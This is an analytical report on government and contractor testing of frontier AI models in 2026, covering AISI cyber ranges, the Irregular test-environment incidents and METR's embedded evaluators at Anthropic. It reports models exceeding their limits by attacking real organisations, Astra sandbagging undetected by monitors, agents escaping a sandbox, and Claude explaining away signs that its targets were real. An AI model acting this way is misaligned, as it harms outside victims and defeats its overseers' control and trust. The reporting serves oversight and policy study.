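Each step of an attack depends on the one before, which separate puzzles don't test. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to break into completely. AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the one-run difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could be chance.

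AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, imitates a site with industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached any industrial controls, so the result doesn't show how well it would attack the controls themselves. Both ranges are also easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because nobody is defending them and no software raises the alarm. AISI's results show that Mythos Preview could break into a weakly defended network on its own, but not how it would do against an active security team.

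By September, AISI was also testing what models do without being asked. It tested OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before release and with the cyber classifiers off. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach a victim through software or a supplier that the victim trusts. All the attacks were simulated, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra still went out of scope in a minority of cases when the testers had made the limits explicit.

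This second kind of test raises different concerns than the first for developers and governments. A model that can hack is useful to some customers, and the developer can restrict who gets it. But a model that attacks systems nobody told it to attack is a problem for every customer, including those with good intentions.

Good test results are also harder to trust than they used to be. Futurum Group reports that Astra's written reasoning is shorter than Sol's and gives monitors less to examine. Under adversarial testing, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect it. An institute that has only a few weeks and access to a model's outputs has little defence against this. It would need more of the internal access described earlier, and the published American terms don't guarantee any.

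After the tests, the institute tells the developer what it found. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do with the findings. Publication, if it happens, comes last. OpenAI had Astra tested before release. It began rolling out the model on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and AISI published the supply-chain results 25 days later, on 28 September.

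### The July test that reached real targets

A model without its usual safeguards can also do damage from inside a government laboratory. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI (2026) traced them to a cyber test it had run 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs (about 8%), AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet without permission.

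AISI had connected the test to the internet so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers. According to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026), the instructions listed the simulated networks to attack and named several systems as off limits. They did not explain what the agents could and couldn't do with the open internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

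AISI contained the activity within about an hour of finding it, but the test had begun on 25 July, so agents had up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that the attempts on real targets failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

*UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that an Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Without the number of runs each model had, these totals don't show that Anthropic's model was more prone to misbehave, since a model tested eight times as often would be expected to misbehave about eight times as often.

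OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery and a day before both organisations published their accounts. A developer might reasonably want to hear sooner that its model had been uncontained on the internet. In response, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and is notified of incidents. Irregular, a private testing contractor, had reported a separate accident with OpenAI's models a few days earlier.

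Without internet access, AISI's agents couldn't have reached anybody, but the test would have been a less realistic imitation of an attack. If developers react by supplying only filtered models in sealed environments, the institutes will learn less about the models that most need testing. Better monitoring and clear instructions would sacrifice much less realism. The US government has moved in that direction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, including confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work.

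### What government findings have changed

The clearest case of a government test improving a product came in 2025 and involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

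CAISI had early access to the system but attacked it only after release, so customers were exposed in the meantime. The early access still helped the testers learn how the product was built before they tried to break it.

In the same period, AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards meant to stop people getting help with biological weapons. OpenAI changed its software in response to some reports and retrained its filters in response to others. This is about as well as voluntary testing can work, because the institute found specific faults, the developer could repair them without delaying anything important, and both wanted them repaired.

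Developers would find it much harder to accept a finding that called for holding back a whole model, and the pressure to do that has come from other parts of government. In June 2026 the White House, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a launch in advance. It is not public whether a CAISI test prompted the request. If one did, this would be the best evidence so far that testing affects releases, but it can't be used as evidence while the test's role is undisclosed.

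### How AISI lost access

In September 2026 the same pressure kept British testers from Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to it. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

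Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the developers are American companies and the government wanted to secure its own systems first.

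De Zoete's letter is somewhat hard to reconcile with that account, because he also wrote that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The two statements can both be true if American testers had finished with Astra first. On that reading, the Americans were already going first, and only the length of the British wait changed. The distinction matters little for pre-release testing, since an institute that receives a model after launch has missed its chance either way.

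Butcher calls the American instruction an order, while Bloomberg and Politico call it a request. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic. In June the government had ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, so it had reason to think an order could follow a request.

The White House changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep early access. He had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

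NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, when asked how long the arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was being realistic. AISI is the best-funded body of its kind and had done nothing to lose its access, but this did not protect that access, because the models belong to American companies and its agreements with them are voluntary.

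### What a government adds, and what can go wrong with it

Governments still have advantages that no rival or private evaluator can easily match. Some of their staff hold security clearances, so they can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers. A private biologist may recognise a dangerous recipe, but an official with the right clearance may know which missing detail has kept people from using it. Governments also run hospitals, power grids and tax systems that an attacker might target, and an early warning gives them time to fix weaknesses in these systems. Narayan said two British government pilots had used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

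CAISI shows how fragile this can be. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president ordered agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence".

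The centre had also stopped publishing its research on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

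Both may be right, and they describe different benefits. Influence helps the government act on a test, but it doesn't help a customer or a foreign ministry decide whether a model is safe. They need to know that the published result is the one the testers reached. An institute that publishes nothing can still improve products in private, but it can't vouch for them.

The American institute does not compete with developers commercially, but it is not fully independent either. The Trump administration wants American developers to lead the world, and NIST says the agreements are partly meant to help it understand "international AI competition". A finding that justified delaying an American model would be unwelcome to the administration for much the same reason as to the company that built it.

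### Access that a developer can't refuse

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

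The Commission can order an evaluation only to check whether a developer is complying, when the documents it has already requested are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of the whole European market. The Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before a launch. CAISI and AISI can't compel developers to give them access, but they often see a model earlier than the Commission can insist on seeing it.

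The Commission's legal powers can be useful even if rarely used. A developer that refuses to share source code with AISI can expect to be asked again next time, while one that refuses the Commission risks a fine. But legal powers can't make up for a lack of skilled staff, and a company forced to open its systems has good reason to provide only what the law requires. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a day partly because nobody was building a legal case.

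American states have turned to audits. Illinois will require them every year from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, because developers now replace their models several times a year. It could establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether managers overruled the results, but it would usually come too late to inform the decision to release a particular model.

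At the federal level, the nearest equivalent is the voluntary White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump's AI task force has also said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. American law still lets developers decide whether to agree to testing before release, and their main reason to agree is to learn about flaws from CAISI before customers find them.

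## Irregular, a red-teaming contractor shared by several developers

Developers also pay private companies to attack their models before release. Irregular, an Israeli company with about 50 employees, runs hacking tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 2026 a mistake in Irregular's test set-up left models from all four developers connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

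### What Irregular sells

Irregular began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). It builds simulated company networks in which a model can act as a hacker, uses them to measure how dangerous the model would be if misused, and also designs defences. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, says in *Partnering with Irregular* that OpenAI has cited Irregular's tests in the system cards (safety documents that accompany a new model) for GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.

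The venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint led an $80 million investment in Irregular in September 2025, when the company put its annual revenue in the "millions" (Irregular, 2025). Brandom (2025) reported in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* that a source close to the deal valued the company at $450 million. A year later, Irregular was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), though the deal had not closed.

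### How a contracted test works

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario behind most of the 2026 accidents. In it, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company obtain data the employee has no right to see. Irregular's engineers invented the company, built its network and gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses where it should find its target. One attempt can run to hundreds of turns. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other model for comparison, and usually has 48 to 72 hours to do so.

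The developer supplies the model. Anthropic provided versions of Claude that kept their safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that normally block misuse. In its prompt, Anthropic also told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But Irregular had built the environment, so Anthropic didn't control whether it was connected to the internet.

Nobody had clear responsibility for watching the tests as they ran. Anthropic generally had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular kept logs, but ordinary security software is little help in reviewing them because it flags nearly everything a model does in a hacking test.

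### How the accidents came to light

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest of the six dated from April, and all of them involved Irregular's test environment.

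In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model caused the third. Neither Irregular nor the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the incidents.

Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

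| Developer | How it found out | When it told the public | Where it put the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and later its models as well |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | From Irregular | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Irregular's set-up, and not the model |

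Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service and altered that company's internal systems. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) cites a report by The Information that identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta told Infosecurity Magazine that it learned of the incident from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective (*Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). In the same article, security specialist Alex Goller suspected either a stunt or carelessness because the developers had so "conveniently" found the same problem at once. The shared contractor is a simpler explanation for the timing, since Irregular was warning its customers that week.

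Google took much longer to go public. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only after a Wall Street Journal report, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. The confirmation came about four months after the test and seven weeks after Irregular's warning. Google said it had notified the three companies and the authorities. It saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That description is fairly generous, because although Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases, it did so only after it had got in.

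Irregular's own account made Google's silence harder to spot. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). It published its post-mortem on 14 August, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). In the summary, Irregular wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". But Google had made no public comment by then, and Irregular had known since late July that Google was affected. Further down, the post more accurately refers to only "some of the relevant parties".

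### Who was to blame

Irregular accepts part of the blame. According to Globes, the company said that it had set up the internet connection wrongly, but also that a particular arrangement in its customers' software had disrupted communication between the companies. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the accidents on human error and time pressure. He added that the fault "was solved during the same day where everything happened", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He must have meant the day it was discovered, because the first break-in was in April and nobody noticed until late July.

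The time pressure probably came from the developers, who want results before a release. They knew the schedule allowed only two or three days to check thousands of long simulations.

Anthropic said it would make its fixes as if it alone were responsible. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

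The second view fits the evidence better. All three Claude models had the same false information, but they behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

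### Was it the same fault?

Irregular says that all the customers' disclosures concern one issue, which came from a single scenario. Its engineers had checked the name of the scenario's fictional company but missed a little-known website that used it. Some models had trouble reaching the simulated company and found the real one on the internet instead.

This name clash recurred across customers. OpenAI and Google both described a fictional target that shared its name with a real one, and Anthropic did so for four of its six runs. The other two victims in Google's case came from the same scenario, in which Gemini searched for the company's name and ended up in systems belonging to others. Meta's public statement mentioned the internet connection but no name, but Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" issue.

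The single scenario doesn't explain all the incidents, though. Anthropic reports that its three incidents happened in different scenarios. Only one involved the clashing name, but all three had the unintended internet connection. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a wider search of about 481 million transcripts in September found four evaluations in which Claude had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. That partner is almost certainly Irregular, since it built the first three.

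So there were at least two faults: the clashing name, which affected one scenario that several customers used, and the open connection, which affected several scenarios. Irregular could fix the first by retiring or renaming one test, but to fix the second, it had to check the network settings of every test it ran.

In OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. ComplexDiscovery rightly warns against treating the summer's accidents as four instances of the same escape.

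Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one misconfigured environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four independent losses of control would be evidence of what models can do. Constantin is right about how the models got onto the internet, but what they did there still depended on the model.

It is also unclear how often this happened. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500, but the two figures cover different sets of tests. Irregular gave no total for all its customers. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", since it had no dates, no named people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for checking them.

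### What sharing a contractor does to the risk

A realistic simulated network is expensive to build, and a contractor with four customers can spread the cost among them. It can also use what it learns from testing one customer's model to decide what to look for in the next.

Sharing a contractor also makes accidents rarer, but each one can affect every customer. As an invented example, suppose any contractor has a 5% chance each year of leaving a test open to the internet. If four developers each hire a different contractor, the chance that at least one of them has an accident is about 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴), and the chance that all four do is about 1 in 160,000. If they share one contractor and its fault reaches every customer, both chances are 5%. The average number of developers affected is 0.2 a year either way.

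A shared contractor may well do better than 5%, because it can put four customers' money into one set of precautions. It can also warn all of them quickly. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic, whereas four separate contractors might each have had to investigate. But a shared contractor can only give that warning once somebody has found the fault, and this one had gone unnoticed for about three months.

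A single faulty test can also distort the results for every developer that uses it. If a model spends hundreds of turns attacking the wrong company, the run is weak evidence of how well it would have done against the intended one. The six known Claude runs are too few to matter much, but a more common fault could skew all four developers' results in the same direction, and they would have no results from a second contractor for comparison.

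Customers don't seem to have punished Irregular for its mistake by leaving. Co-founder Omer Nevo said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. Its reported valuation has more than tripled since 2025. Perhaps the customers consider the mistake small and easily fixed. They also have few specialists to choose from, so Irregular risks less from a mistake than a contractor with many competitors would.

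### What changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed the internal ones after a brief pause, and had resumed external tests of unreleased models by 31 August.

It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, tests now run in an isolated environment that can connect only to the model's own API. Before every evaluation, testers should verify the isolation and have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.

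Testers should confirm that each task can be completed, because in two of Anthropic's three incidents Claude went looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. They should also now tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The new wording still works as an instruction if the network is misconfigured, whereas the old wording would be false and give the model a reason to think that everything it finds is fake.

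Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and expanded its manual checks of what models do. It plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time. It also promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no date.

Some tests may still need an internet connection. Bloomberg reports that Lahav and AISI have both argued for controlled access. Anthropic will consider such access case by case, depending on whether it can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the test's limits.

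### What a testing contract could require

Isolation checks and live monitoring are the terms most clearly in force. Anthropic resumed external testing with both in place. A monitor given the limits of the exercise must track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alert a person to any violation and end the run. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a tester that skips a check would breach its contract.

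A contract could also cover faults discovered after a test has finished. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to learn, months later, whether its runs used a faulty configuration. The contractor would have to record which version ran, which settings it used and who approved them. Irregular warned its customers in July, but there is no public evidence that its contracts required it to.

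Victims need to know about an incident quickly because they may have to change passwords or look for further damage. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations three days later, although it was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July. A contract could set a deadline for notifying victims and specify whether the developer or the contractor does it.

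The nearest public standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. The agencies recommend coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company complains that the agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or test AI agents and offered little to those the agents attack.

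The agencies' definition of a control incident could also cause arguments, because it covers only significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that break its operator's limits. Irregular's scenario told models to attack a company by name, and they attacked a real company with that name. Irregular says the models had no instructions to go outside the simulation, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting the incident could argue that they did. A contract could avoid this problem by requiring notice whenever a test touches an outsider's system, whatever the model's instructions were.

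Liability is the least settled of these terms. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said a mainstream security company could face lawsuits and regulators for similar mistakes. No liability terms between Irregular and its customers are public. Such terms could settle which company ultimately pays, but a victim could still sue either one, because the victim never signed the contract. A developer might want Irregular to promise to cover the developer's losses, but one bad escape could cost more than the assets and insurance of a 50-person company would cover.

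## METR's staff inside Anthropic

Irregular tested its customers' models on networks it had built and ran itself. In September 2026 the heads of several developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, a more intrusive arrangement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in an essay of 12 September, in which he also called on the industry to slow down. He wanted the evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment, and within days the company said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

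On 29 September executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's, because a company could probably keep it by paying an auditor to read its safety documents once a year.

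### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators published their own terms before either company had announced any. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, set out five conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology.

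1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. A developer shouldn't own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Evaluators should disclose any conflicts of interest that remain.
2. Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise, covering the main risks. They should be free to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
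3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to go straight to the company's board. The company may redact a report, but only within a time limit and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Developers shouldn't retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering findings. This includes lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that will continue whatever they find.
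5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The promise of full editorial control is hard to reconcile with the right to redact intellectual property, because the category is broad enough for a developer to include a lot of evidence about a model's risks.

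The letter gives the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write such terms down. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest, which evaluators answer publicly. In its answers for GPT-6 Astra, according to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that it had received four of the five business days of pre-release testing OpenAI had agreed to, and that it had reduced the scope of its assessment. It added that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure lets readers know that it had a fifth of the recommended minimum.

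### The terms announced in October

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to a rival. Two proposed safeguards were to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked and to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it harder for a worried engineer to speak freely. Neither measure appears in accounts of the final deal.

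Anthropic announced that deal on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The deal gives the six METR employees laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

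METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may then tell readers what kind of information was redacted and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, without revealing the information itself.

These terms are far better than METR's earlier ones. Three weeks before, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which it had run over 10 business days through an API. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before it went into the model's system card. METR approved the final wording, but readers couldn't tell what Anthropic had changed.

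Press accounts identify customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as sensitive, but disagree about whether METR can see this material. Early articles from CNA and UA.News say Anthropic can redact it from a report. A later NDTV version says METR cannot see it at all, and Punto Informatico says both restrictions apply. Punto Informatico's account is probably right, since a METR employee without access to the material could still pick up details in conversation that Anthropic would want removed.

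There may also be more than three redaction categories. Punto Informatico describes the categories as fixed in advance, but it and CNA both give these three as examples. Without the full list, readers can't easily tell whether Anthropic has kept to it.

METR doesn't accept payment for this kind of work, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers have given it free access to their models and the associated computing. It is funded by donations, and its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The press accounts give no end date or notice period for the placement.

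### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public | None named |
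| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides get to know each other.

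A probation period makes sense for access to secrets but is harder to defend for publication. A new evaluator needs Anthropic's good opinion to move up, which gives it a reason to be gentle, and Anthropic can also block what it writes.

Accenture's position is less clear. In mid-September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, and NPR expected Faculty's staff to have employee-like access. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. A month later Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early and more limited. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

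### What METR has published since

Between the announcement and 23 November, METR published four relevant reports, but it presented none of them as the embedded team's work. One was about OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. The other three were about Anthropic: separate reviews of the August risk report's sections on misalignment and automated research, and a long assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

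The long assessment began well before the embedding commitment and was separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so the work overlapped with the placement by at least two weeks.

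The assessment is still the best available guide to what METR can do with deep access. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

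Being inside Anthropic let METR make a correction that no outsider could have made. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, but METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR could also examine weak internal evidence and discount it. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company 12 times faster.

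Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than METR would like.

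McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and an outsider can't tell which of the two reasons led to a particular redaction.

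The October terms should make redactions on this scale harder. Anthropic's announcement is known to cover three categories, and helping rivals to go faster isn't one of them, although some of the missing evidence may well concern architecture. If the embedded team's first report has as many gaps as this one, either the list of categories is longer than the press accounts suggest or Anthropic is reading it very broadly.

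### How the deal measures up

METR largely meets the condition on independence. No developer owns it, and it takes no money from AI companies or their employees. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators also shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is weaker on operational independence, since it can't assess Anthropic without Anthropic's systems. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that getting free computing and access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It has also disclosed that some of the people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Accenture fails the condition outright because of its joint business with Anthropic.

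Anthropic only partly meets the condition on using several evaluators. METR is its only evaluator in the top tier, and SecureBio, which covers a different risk, can't publish without permission. If the two disagreed, readers might hear only METR's side.

METR's right to publish without approval and to dispute redactions in public is a real gain in openness, but METR cannot overturn a redaction. No account of the deal mentions an independent person who could overrule Anthropic, a time limit on redactions, or a right to speak to the board. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. According to NDTV, METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, which covers the last of these proposals.

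The accounts mention no protection against retaliation either. METR relies on donations, so Anthropic can't cut off its funding. But Anthropic could take back the laptops, and no publicly known safeguard would prevent that.

METR's access comes close to the fifth condition, because it is comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The letter allows a developer to withhold customers' and third parties' data, but not model architecture or legally privileged information, which might include lawyers' advice about an incident that METR is investigating. The press accounts of the architecture limit may mean that METR can study the architecture and Anthropic only removes the details from its reports, which would be an ordinary redaction to protect intellectual property. If METR can't see the architecture at all, the deal falls short of the condition.

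### Why model architecture matters

A model's architecture is the design of its network, including how its layers connect and what they pass to one another. It affects whether anyone can monitor the model by reading its chain-of-thought.

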